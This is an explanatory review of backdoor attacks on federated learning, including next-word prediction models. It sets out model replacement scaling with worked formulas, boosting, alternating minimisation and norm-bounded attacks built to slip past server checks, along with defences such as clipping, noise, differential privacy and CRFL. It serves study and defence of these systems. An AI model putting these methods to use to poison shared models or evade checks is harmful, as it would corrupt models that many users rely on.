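# Backdoor attacks in federated and distributed learning

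## Federated training and how a backdoor gets into it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without the parties handing over that data. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The server averages the clients' changes and applies the result to the shared model, called the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind.

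A backdoor is behaviour chosen by an attacker that appears only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works about as well as before. In federated learning, an attacker can implant a backdoor without breaking into the server. Li, Lan and colleagues define the attack in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* as implanting a backdoor in the global model by compromising one or more clients. Everyone who uses the global model then has the backdoor. For example, a keyboard might suggest a certain brand after a certain phrase, or an image classifier might label cars with racing stripes as birds.

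### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Let n be the total number of clients. At the start of round t the server draws m of them at random and sends each one the current global model, G(t). Client i starts from G(t) and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, computes which way each parameter should move to reduce the error on that batch, moves the parameters a little in that direction and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes over its data the client has a local model, L_i. It sends the server the difference L_i − G(t), which is its update. The server then computes

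G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) · Σ (L_i − G(t))

where the sum runs over the m sampled clients and η (eta) is the server's learning rate. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used the rule in this form. If η equals n/m, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/m, and the new global model is simply the average of the local models. A smaller η makes for a smaller step. In their image experiments n was 100, m was 10 and η was 1, so each round moved the global model a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten local models.

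Federated averaging (FedAvg), the original rule of McMahan and colleagues, weights each client in proportion to the number of examples it holds. Many security studies weight clients equally instead because, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks works better when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers, each on its own 600 images. The average of a pair performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In every round of FedAvg, all sampled clients, including malicious ones, start from G(t). This is part of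 the reason a malicious client's contribution can combine with the honest ones.

### Clients and data that the server cannot inspect

How much one client can influence the model depends a good deal on how many other clients there are. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) distinguish two settings in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. In one, cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. There are typically a million to ten billion of them, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part only once. Google used cross-device training for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it for its own keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri".

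Cross-silo training typically joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or financial firms. The server can identify each one, they are almost always available, and each may take part in every round. An attacker inside one of ten hospitals could therefore send an update every round, and under an unweighted average that update would have a tenth of the weight. An attacker who has taken over one phone may get to send only one update, with a small weight.

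The clients' data also differ. If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, a model's error on one client's data would on average equal its error on all the data. This is the IID case (independent and identically distributed). Real clients are non-IID because people write about and photograph different things, and one client's data can be a very poor guide to the whole. Laboratory studies often imitate this by splitting a public dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly sets how much of each class a client gets. A lower value of its parameter α makes the split more uneven. Published backdoor studies have used values from 0.2 to 0.9, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

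Non-IID data help an attacker. Honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates, and much of the purpose of federated learning is to learn from such data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should therefore accept even local models that have low accuracy and lie far from the global model. A server that accepts such models has weaker grounds for rejecting a malicious one.

The server also cannot check the clients' training examples or their labels, because the examples stay on the clients' devices. Federated learning exists largely to keep private data there, such as the passwords and messages people type on their phones. The frameworks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined did not verify that a client had trained as instructed, either. Some systems also hide each client's update from the server, because an update can leak information about the data behind it. *Towards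 Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that do this with cryptographic protocols. The main example is secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates.

### Triggers and how to measure a backdoor

The oldest kind of trigger is a pixel pattern, such as a small white patch in the corner of an image. The attacker trains the model to give a chosen label to any image with the patch, and must later add the patch to each image they want the model to misclassify.

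A semantic trigger is a property of the scene or the text itself, so nobody has to alter the digital input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose three features of car images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes: green paint (30 images in the dataset), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall in the background (12). The attack was meant to make the model label such cars as birds. For a model that predicts the next word, the trigger was the beginning of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the attacker's chosen continuation was "delicious". An ordinary user who types those words activates the backdoor without knowing it. The attacker can also control when the backdoor activates by choosing a feature that does not occur by accident, such as an unusual hat.

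A third kind, the edge-case backdoor, uses rare natural inputs. The attacker relabels whole inputs of a sort that honest clients seldom or never hold. This kind overlaps with semantic triggers, since a striped wall behind a car is also rare. Both depend on whether honest clients have similar examples with correct labels, because training on those examples counteracts the backdoor.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that an untampered model misclassifies it. It exploits the model's existing boundaries between classes, whereas a backdoor moves those boundaries during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that pixel patterns are the weaker threat, because an attacker who can alter the input anyway could use an adversarial example without poisoning the model. Their argument does not apply to semantic triggers. To make cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign, an attacker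 without a backdoor would have to alter hundreds of billboards.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is the global model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants a high ASR and unchanged main-task accuracy, since a drop in accuracy could reveal the attack.

The car experiments measured ASR on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out images per trigger, so the result shows that the backdoor carried over to near copies but is weaker evidence about striped cars in general. A clean model can also have an ASR above zero, since it labels some triggered images as birds by chance or because they are birds. In the pixel-pattern test, that baseline was 10%.

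### What the attacker controls

An attacker can gain control of a client by infecting a phone with malware or by joining one of the crowd-sourced projects that accept anyone who runs the software, modified or not. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which most later work broadly follows, the attacker then controls everything on that client, including the training data, the training procedure (such as the learning rate and number of passes), and the parameters it submits. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round.

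The attacker cannot control the server's aggregation rule or how honest clients train. It also cannot choose when it takes part, because the server selects clients at random. Earlier research on poisoning, by contrast, assumed an attacker who could corrupt a considerable part of the training data but could not control the training process. Studies differ on how much the attacker knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which detector the server runs, on the principle that security should not depend on keeping a method secret. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule.

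These powers allow two kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the training data, by adding triggers and changing labels, and then trains as instructed. This does not require modified software; typing the right sentences into a keyboard app might be enough. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure or the update itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered the training procedure before they changed the size of the update. Their malicious image client trained for six passes at a starting learning rate of 0.05, where honest clients made two passes at 0.1, and their malicious word-prediction client computed the error only on the last word of the trigger sentence. Most model-poisoning attacks also use poisoned data, so it is more useful to distinguish attacks by whether they need anything beyond poisoned data.

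### The BackFed benchmark

Published attacks are hard to compare because nearly every study chose its own settings. Some studies put a malicious client in a single round, some in one round out of every few, and some in every round of a long stretch. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run attacks and defences under common conditions. Its first version contains 14 attacks and 17 defences. They also found errors in published attack code that had inflated results.

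Dao and colleagues use CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, for their main image experiments. They divide CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.5, and the server samples 10 clients per round. FEMNIST is already divided by writer, which makes it non-IID. It has 3,550 clients, and the server samples 30 per round. Training first runs without an attacker until the model converges. For CIFAR-10, this takes 2,000 rounds and gives a main-task accuracy of 74.01%.

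The attack then runs for 300 rounds. The attacker controls 10% of all clients, and whenever the server samples a malicious client, that client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch. On CIFAR-10, the server samples one malicious client per round on average, and none in about a third of the rounds. After the attack, training continues for 300 clean rounds to measure how long the backdoor lasts. BackFed reports the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest ASR in any round, and the lifespan, which is the number of clean rounds in which ASR stays above 50%.

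Random sampling makes this test harder for attackers than many earlier ones. The malicious clients also each hold different data, whereas several earlier studies gave them all the same set. However, the 10% share of malicious clients is generous to attackers, because although it means only ten clients in the CIFAR-10 experiment, it would mean 100,000 compromised devices in a population of one million phones.

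The server in BackFed can read every update, which rules out secure aggregation, and has no clean data to test models on. Its learning rate must be converted to fit the rule above, because Dao and colleagues divide the sum of updates by the number of sampled clients instead of by n. Their rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to η = 1 in that rule. A revised version of *BackFed*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds that most of the attacks need so much training time that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline.

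### Why averaging dilutes a poisoned update

Suppose a malicious client trains a model X that contains the backdoor and sends the unscaled difference X − G(t). The server multiplies it by η/n. With n = 100 and η = 1, this update moves the global model 1% of the way to X, while nine honest updates push it in directions unrelated to the backdoor. The word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 83,293 clients and η = 800, so one update again had a weight of about 1%.

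Repeated updates move the global model toward X only slowly. If X stayed fixed and the honest clients neither helped nor hindered, the attacker would need 69 such updates to bring the model halfway to X. The server samples a given client in one round out of ten, so a single client would need roughly 690 rounds. Honest training on correctly labelled examples may undo part of this progress. But a network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters, so a backdoor may start to work long before the halfway point.

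Experiments with few malicious clients agree with the arithmetic. In the tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, data poisoning by one client in one round left no backdoor, and with a pixel pattern ASR stayed at the 10% floor. On CIFAR-10, a data-poisoning attacker needed 20% of the clients to match an attacker who enlarged the updates and had only 1%. For word prediction, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of data-poisoning clients needed to reach an ASR of 50%. The figure is 400 in the introduction but 2.5% of participants in the results section, which would be about 2,000.

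An attacker with enough clients and rounds can still overcome dilution. In the first version of BackFed, data poisoning with a fixed patch reached an average ASR of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 65.2% on FEMNIST by the end of the attack window, against a server that used plain averaging. An attacker with only one client and one round can't rely on repetition, but knows roughly what the server will do to the update. If the server will multiply the update by η/n, the client can first multiply it by n/η.

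## Scaling a malicious update so that it survives averaging

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this method model replacement, because the attacker tries to make the next global model equal to its own backdoored model X. The attacker sets the result of the server's averaging rule to X and solves for the update to submit.

### Deriving the submission

Suppose that one of the m sampled clients is malicious. Let G be the current global model, L* the model that the malicious client submits, and S the sum of the other m − 1 clients' updates. The server computes

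G(t+1) = G + (η/n) · [(L* − G) + S]

Setting G(t+1) equal to X and solving for L* gives

L* = (n/η)(X − G) + G − S

The attacker has X and G, and may know or guess n/η, but it cannot see the other clients' updates and so does not know S. Bagdasaryan and colleagues leave S out, on the grounds that honest updates nearly cancel each other once the global model is close to convergence. The submission is then

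L* ≈ (n/η)(X − G) + G

For example, a model might have a single parameter, with G = 1.00, X = 1.20, n = 100 and η = 1. The attacker multiplies the difference between X and G, 0.20, by 100 and adds G, which gives a submission of 21.00, or an update of 20.00. The server multiplies that update by 1/100 and adds the result, 0.20, to the old value. If the honest updates cancel out, the new global parameter is 1.20, as the attacker wanted. Without scaling, it would have been 1.002.

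### When the honest updates cancel

Leaving out S causes an error of (η/n) · S in the new global model, which is the distance the honest clients would have moved the model anyway. If nine honest clients each raise the parameter by 0.05, S is 0.45 and the parameter ends up at 1.2045 instead of 1.20. The error is larger when the server takes a plain average of ten local models, which corresponds to η = 10. The attacker then needs a factor of only 10, but the honest clients move the parameter by 0.045, so it ends up at 1.245.

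The size of S also depends on the stage of training. In early rounds, all clients learn the same patterns, such as frequent words and basic image shapes, so their updates point in similar directions and add up. Later, each client's update mostly reflects the peculiarities of its own data, so the updates largely cancel in the sum.

Late attacks also benefit because honest updates are smaller by then and do less to overwrite the backdoor in the following rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds and planted the same backdoor at different points. The model soon lost backdoors planted in the very early rounds, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to stay for a long time. A service that keeps training a converged model gives the attacker more chances to take part at a good time.

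The assumption that honest updates cancel doesn't always hold. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, derived the same formula for a server that averages all N clients' updates in every round, but found that the honest updates in their experiments did not cancel. They replaced the factor N with a number between 1 and N that they tuned by experiment. This number had to be larger when the clients' data were more similar, plausibly because clients with similar data change the model in similar ways, so the attacker has to counteract a larger combined change.

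### Using a smaller or larger factor

An attacker can also multiply X − G by a different factor γ. The global model then moves a fraction γη/n of the way from G to X. In the one-parameter example, a factor of 50 gives 1.10, halfway between G and X. A neural network may already show the backdoor at that point.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried different scaling factors γ on word prediction, where n/η was about 100. A factor of 100 brought ASR to 100% in the next global model. Smaller factors still gave high ASR, and they kept the submitted model closer to G and more accurate on ordinary text. Factors above 100 did not ruin the global model's accuracy, so the attacker has some room for error. An attacker that does not know n and η can raise γ each time it takes part and test whether the backdoor works in the global model it receives.

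Several malicious clients in the same round have to coordinate. If two of them each submitted the full 21.00 in the example, the parameter would overshoot to 1.40. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore had such clients split one scaled update.

### Experiments with images and text

For the CIFAR-10 experiments with car triggers, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a network with 2.7 million parameters and divided the 50,000 training images among the 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. Only the attacker had training images with the trigger features: 27 green cars, 18 cars with racing stripes and 9 cars in front of striped walls.

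The attacker trained X on the trigger images and 640 ordinary ones, with 20 trigger images in each batch of 64. The ordinary images are necessary because X will become everyone's model and must also classify ordinary inputs well. The attacker added random noise to the trigger images to help the backdoor work on new images.

In the single-shot test, the attacker took part in one round, after five clean rounds and before 95 more. ASR immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy was unaffected. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest clients' images, and that honest training therefore overwrites that backdoor sooner.

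Model replacement also worked with a pixel pattern, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images, or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With fewer, the attacker's model X overfitted and labelled most images as birds. An attacker who controlled one typical client out of 100 would have far fewer images than that.

The word-prediction experiments used Reddit posts. Each user counted as one client, with 247 posts on average, and the server sampled 100 clients per round. The model was a recurrent network with 10 million parameters. The attacker chose ten trigger sentences and a final word to complete each one, such as "Bing" after "search online using". It put each completed sentence at the end of many different passages so that the backdoor would work regardless of the preceding text. Here too, ASR reached almost 100% right after a single malicious update.

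One update could carry all ten backdoors. The attacker trained the model X until it predicted the chosen word at least 95% of the time for every trigger, then scaled the update as before. The next global model had an attack success rate of at least 90% on each backdoor, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also compared model replacement with data poisoning over 100 rounds, varying the share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, a single client using model replacement did as well as 20 using data poisoning. On Reddit, model replacement reached a mean ASR of 50% with about eight of the roughly 83,000 clients (0.01%). The paper gives two inconsistent figures for data poisoning, 400 clients and 2.5% of clients. Even the lower figure, 400, is roughly 50 times as many clients as model replacement needed.

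### Why others saw accuracy fall

Shi and colleagues found that earlier scaling attacks sharply reduced main-task accuracy, especially on non-IID data, and attributed this to enlarging the whole update. Their finding need not contradict the CIFAR-10 result, because after a full replacement the global model is only as good as X. An attacker whose data cover few classes may train an X that loses accuracy on the others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave their attacker a fairly varied set of ordinary images and a low learning rate that kept X near G.

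Zawad, Ali and colleagues multiplied the weights of malicious models by 5 and by 10 in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021). ASR improved only slightly and accuracy fell. However, half of the clients in each round were malicious in their standard setup, so averaging diluted the backdoor much less even without scaling. If they kept that share in the scaling test, a factor of 10 would have moved the global model about five times as far as X. Their result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker with one client, who needs scaling far more and is less likely to overshoot.

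### Explicit boosting

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar attack in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their attacker wants the global model to mislabel particular inputs chosen in advance, usually just one. The input contains no trigger, so this goal is narrower than a backdoor that works on every input with a certain feature, but averaging dilutes the malicious update in the same way.

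Bhagoji and colleagues call their method explicit boosting. The malicious client starts from the global model G, trains on the chosen input with the wrong label, and obtains a preliminary update d. It then sends λ · d, where the boosting factor λ (lambda) is 1/α_m and α_m is the weight that the server gives to the client's update. The server multiplies λ · d by α_m, which leaves d. With equal weights and a plain average, this is the same multiplication as in model replacement.

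Their main test used Fashion-MNIST, which contains 60,000 greyscale images of clothing and shoes in ten classes. The data were IID, and the server used all ten clients in every round. The one malicious client boosted its updates tenfold to make the global model classify a particular sandal as a sneaker. The model's confidence in the wrong label was 0.63 in round 2 and 0.99 in round 4, and it still reached good accuracy on other images. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the malicious client's data without boosting had no such effect. These conditions favoured the attacker more than those of the single-shot tests, since the malicious client had a tenth of the total weight and took part in every round.

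In a harder version, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round. The misclassification disappeared in some rounds when only honest clients took part, but it was there at the end of training.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried implicit boosting, in which the client searches directly for an update that will produce the wrong label after the server scales it down, instead of multiplying a finished update. This scaling also shrinks the gradient with respect to the update by the factor α_m, so the search is slow. It took about 2,000 steps per round, four times as long as an honest client's training, and succeeded in only four of ten rounds. A server might drop a client that was consistently this late.

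An attacker that takes part in successive rounds can do better by estimating the honest updates instead of ignoring them. It subtracts its own contribution from the change in the global model and uses the remainder as a guess at the honest clients' next updates. Starting its training from G plus this guess raised the confidence in round 2 from 0.63 to 0.82. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried subtracting the scaled guess from the finished update, which is equivalent to putting an estimate of S back into the formula for L*. This made the attack less successful and disturbed the training of the global model.

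### Alternating minimisation

Explicit boosting is easy to detect if the server can test each update. When Bhagoji and colleagues added the boosted update alone to the global model, the resulting model's validation accuracy was always more than ten percentage points below the global model's. They therefore had the attacker also try to keep its model accurate on ordinary data and its update close to the average honest update from the previous round.

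Their first version combined all three aims in one training objective, with λ multiplying only the error on the chosen input. The server's accuracy test then let the update through in 10 of 15 rounds. The second version, alternating minimisation, pursues the aims in turn. In each pass of local training, the malicious client

1. trains on the chosen input with the wrong label to get a small change in the parameters;
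2. multiplies that change by λ and adds it to its local model;
3. trains on ordinary data, with a penalty for distance from the previous honest updates, and begins the next pass from the result.

For each training step towards the wrong label, the malicious client took ten steps of ordinary training. The client scaled up only the malicious part of the update, and the ordinary training that followed repaired much of the damage to accuracy. The submitted model was nearly as accurate as the global model, and its update's distances from the honest ones were within the usual range.

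The attack took effect more slowly. Bhagoji and colleagues write that it achieved high confidence from round 2, but their table gives a confidence of 0.17 for that round and 0.88 for round 4. The benefit to accuracy was clearer on a second dataset, used to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Explicit boosting reduced the global model's accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%, whereas alternating minimisation kept it at 84% with a confidence of about 0.7 in the wrong answer.

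Bhagoji and colleagues state that model replacement, which boosts the entire update, is "ineffective when the model has not converged". Bagdasaryan and colleagues maintain that it works in any round, though better near convergence. The formula supports Bagdasaryan and colleagues for the round of the attack itself, provided that S is small or the server's learning rate is low. But their long training run shows that an early backdoor may not last long, so an attacker who wants to affect the finished model has good reason to wait or to attack repeatedly.

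### Should the attacker learn faster or slower?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues lowered the attacker's learning rate to half the honest rate for images and a tenth of it for text, to keep X close to G and make the backdoor last. Bhagoji and colleagues relied on boosting instead. The code released with *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) lists a rate of 0.001 for both attacker and honest clients.

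Whether boosting counts as raising the learning rate depends partly on definition. Lachnit and Karame point out that enlarging an update mimics a higher local rate. For one step of plain gradient descent the two are identical, because the length of the step is proportional to the rate. Over many steps they differ, because a high rate changes where each later gradient is computed and can make training unstable, while boosting scales the total update after the client has finished training. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained X slowly and then made the resulting update 100 times longer.

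When the attacker used a low learning rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments, ASR dropped soon after the attack and later rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that slow training finds an X very close to G, where most of the surrounding models do not have the backdoor. Honest clients train at higher rates and soon move the global model away from X, although it often drifts back to a model with the backdoor. A higher rate for the attacker prevents the initial drop but puts X further from G, which makes the update easier to notice.

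Lachnit and Karame tested higher learning rates on four later attacks, though not on model replacement itself. Raising the attacker's learning rate helped up to a point. In one attack, FCBA, doubling it from the honest rate of 0.1 to 0.2 added about 11 percentage points to ASR. At much higher rates, FCBA sometimes made the global model collapse to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Lachnit and Karame attribute the collapse to FCBA also scaling its updates. An attacker who combines a high learning rate with a large scaling factor may therefore ruin the model they are trying to backdoor.

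### The length of the scaled update

The obvious weakness of model replacement is that the scaled update is far longer than an honest one. An update's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an honest client's update is about as long as X − G, the attacker's is about n/η times as long, or 100 times in both of the main experiments. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the attack as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

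The attacker can shorten the update by choosing an easier backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the length of updates scaled by a factor of 80 for variants of the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious". The original required an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" halved the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer word "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Rare triggers and common target words therefore require shorter updates, and planting several backdoors at once requires longer ones.

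When the attacker's goal is very narrow, the malicious update can be unremarkable in size even after boosting. In the sandal experiment, it changed fewer parameters than an honest update, and its values covered a smaller range. One likely reason is that the malicious client has little left to change once the global model already mislabels the sandal.

An attacker who expects the server to check updates can also scale only up to a permitted length (train-and-scale) or train X to resemble an honest model (constrain-and-scale). If the attacker does neither, the server can undo the scaling by norm clipping, which shrinks any update that is too long. If the limit in the one-parameter example were 0.20, the server would cut the attacker's 20.00 to 0.20 before averaging, and the global parameter would move only from 1.00 to 1.002.

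## Limits on update size, added noise and the guarantees they give

### Norm clipping

A server that uses norm clipping sets a maximum length M for updates. It leaves shorter updates as they are and shrinks longer ones to length M without changing their direction. If ‖Δ‖ is the length of an update Δ, the server replaces Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

and then averages as usual.

In the one-parameter example, a bound of 0.3 limits each malicious update to moving the parameter by at most 0.003, however large the update was when the client sent it. The attacker needs 67 malicious updates to move the parameter from 1.00 to 1.20, even if honest clients never push it back. A single malicious client sampled in one round out of ten would need about 670 rounds.

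Clipping slows down an attack that would otherwise take one round. The server can slow it further by lowering the bound M, but this also shortens honest updates, especially those of clients with unusual data. Clipping does little against an attacker who only poisons data, because the resulting update may be no longer than an honest one. The server must also know each update's length to clip it. Secure aggregation hides that length, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough.

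### Attacks that stay within the bound

An attacker who knows M can make sure that the server has nothing to clip. The bound is hard to keep secret in some systems, because the server sends it to all clients. The simplest method is train-and-scale, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The malicious client trains its backdoored model X without any restriction and then multiplies the difference X − G by

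γ = M / ‖X − G‖

so that the update has exactly the permitted length. In the example, γ is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and the client submits 1.30.

After averaging, train-and-scale moves the global model a short way along the straight line from G to X. The backdoor works at X, but it may not work at a point so close to G. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, therefore had the attacker search for a backdoored model within reach. Suppose that the server's averaging divides an update by β. An update of length M then moves the global model by M/β, so the attacker looks for a model no further than that from G. The malicious client

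1. trains on backdoor examples and ordinary ones for a while;
2. moves its model straight back to the distance M/β if it has strayed further;
3. repeats these steps several times and finally multiplies the resulting update by β.

This is projected gradient descent. With one parameter, it gives the same result as train-and-scale, but with millions of parameters, many models lie at the same distance from G, and the backdoor may work in some of them. Sun and colleagues point out that stronger attacks may exist. An attacker could search directly for the most harmful update of length M, or plan a series of updates over several rounds.

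### Tests of clipping and weak noise

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from EMNIST, with 3,383 writers as clients and roughly 100 images per writer. The server sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the global model to classify the sevens of 30 particular writers, about 300 images, as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of these sevens, which made the attack harder in this respect than in the car experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

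In some runs, one malicious client took part in every round, equivalent to an attacker controlling 3.3% of all clients. In others, it took part in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33%. Sampling malicious clients at random gave similar results, though the attack was slightly more effective on the fixed schedule. Even without clipping, the backdoor was much less effective when the attacker controlled under 1% of the clients.

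In the clipping test, the malicious client took part in every round and used projected gradient descent. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting the norm to 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but the attack became much weaker when the server also added a little Gaussian noise to the parameters. Sun and colleagues give 0.025 as the variance of this noise in their text but as its standard deviation in a figure. If the figure is right, the standard deviation would be about six times smaller than the text implies.

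Noise is as likely to push the model towards the backdoor as away from it, so it does not cancel a steady push by the attacker. A plausible explanation for its effect is that it damages both the main task and the backdoor a little in every round, and the many honest clients repair the main task faster than one malicious client can repair the backdoor.

The bound on update size worked at 3 but failed at 5, which is a narrow gap, and Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise. A server training on a new task has no known attack to tune them against.

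Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the EMNIST experiment. After 300 rounds, ASR reached about 88% without a defence and 16% with a bound of 5 and weak noise. The defences worked less well on text. On Reddit comments, a bound of 10 left ASR between 60% and 70% for three different backdoors. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, a bound of 15 left ASR at about 43%, and adding weak noise lowered it only to about 35%.

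The BackFed benchmark of Dao and colleagues separately tests clipping against the two kinds of attack it has to handle. In the single-shot test, all of the attacker's clients take part in one round and scale up their updates. The multi-shot test is the 300-round data-poisoning attack with a fixed patch. The table gives ASR with and without clipping.

| Attack | Dataset | Plain averaging | Norm clipping |
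|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot, scaled | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Single-shot, scaled | FEMNIST | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Multi-shot, fixed patch | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Multi-shot, fixed patch | FEMNIST | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Clipping stopped the scaled attack but made little difference to the patient one, as the one-parameter example would suggest. It did make the CIFAR-10 backdoor fade sooner, after 127 clean rounds instead of 263. Without an attack, clipping lowered main-task accuracy on FEMNIST slightly, from 74.8% to 73.3%. It did not reduce the ASR of the edge-case backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), which on CIFAR-10 was 46.6% without clipping and 46.8% with it.

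### Differential privacy

Differentially private training also uses clipping and noise. The server clips each client's update, averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise proportional to the clipping bound. Client-level differential privacy limits how much any one client can affect the outcome of training. Roughly, replacing one client with another can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. Sun and colleagues followed the same steps but added much less noise than a reasonable privacy guarantee requires, so they called their defence weak differential privacy.

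The formal guarantee holds whatever a client sends, so it also limits backdoors. Suppose that training with random noise produces a model that gives an image label A with probability p_A and label B with probability p_B. If we ignore δ, a malicious client can lower p_A by at most a factor of e^ε and raise p_B by at most the same factor. Label A therefore remains more likely than B as long as p_A is more than e^(2ε) times p_B. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) examines this link between privacy and robustness.

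For ε = 3, a value that Naseri and colleagues tested, e^(2ε) is about 403, so p_A would have to be more than about 403 times p_B for the guarantee to hold against one malicious client. For two malicious clients the exponent doubles, and p_A would have to be more than 160,000 times p_B. A useful guarantee against even a few clients therefore needs a much smaller ε, which requires more noise and lowers accuracy.

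Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise settings that stopped their attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. They trained a word-prediction model with 1,000 clients per round and let the attacker use train-and-scale. With 50 malicious clients, the attack still worked for some trigger sentences. For five of the ten sentences, the backdoored model was farther from the global model than a clipping bound of 15 allowed. Clipping hindered the attack more than noise did, and the attack success rate was still 25% at the strongest noise mentioned, 0.1.

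Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no loss of performance. But their attacker controlled one client in 30, and honest clients held correct labels for the same sevens, which worked against the attack. Recognising digits is also much easier than predicting the next word, so it may tolerate more clipping and noise. The two groups of researchers disagree more about how strong an attacker to prepare for than about how clipping works.

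In a variant called local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it, so the server never sees the exact update. Each client must add much more noise, because it cannot rely on the others' noise. In tests by Naseri and colleagues, this lowered main-task accuracy on EMNIST from around 90% with clipping alone to 62% with ε = 3. A malicious client can also leave out its own noise. Researchers continue to design backdoors for differentially private training, as in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026).

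### CRFL: a certificate based on clipping and noise

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's prediction on a given input, whereas tests can only show that a defence stops the attacks tried against it. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave the first certificate designed for backdoors in federated learning.

In CRFL, the server clips the global model instead of the clients' updates. After each round of averaging, it scales the model's parameter vector down to length ρ if it is longer, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After the last round, it makes 1,000 copies of the finished model, adds fresh noise to each, and classifies every test input by a vote among the copies. The noise helps the proof because enough of it makes two nearby models, such as one from clean training and one from poisoned training, hard to tell apart, so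 the votes of their noisy copies are similar.

The theorem concerns one test input at a time. If the leading label is far enough ahead in the vote, the poisoned model gives the same prediction as a cleanly trained model would, provided that the attackers changed each poisoned training example by less than a certain distance, called the certified radius. The radius grows with the noise and with the lead in the vote. It shrinks when there are more malicious clients, or when those clients have a larger share of poisoned examples, use a larger scaling factor, carry more weight in the average, or take more or longer training steps.

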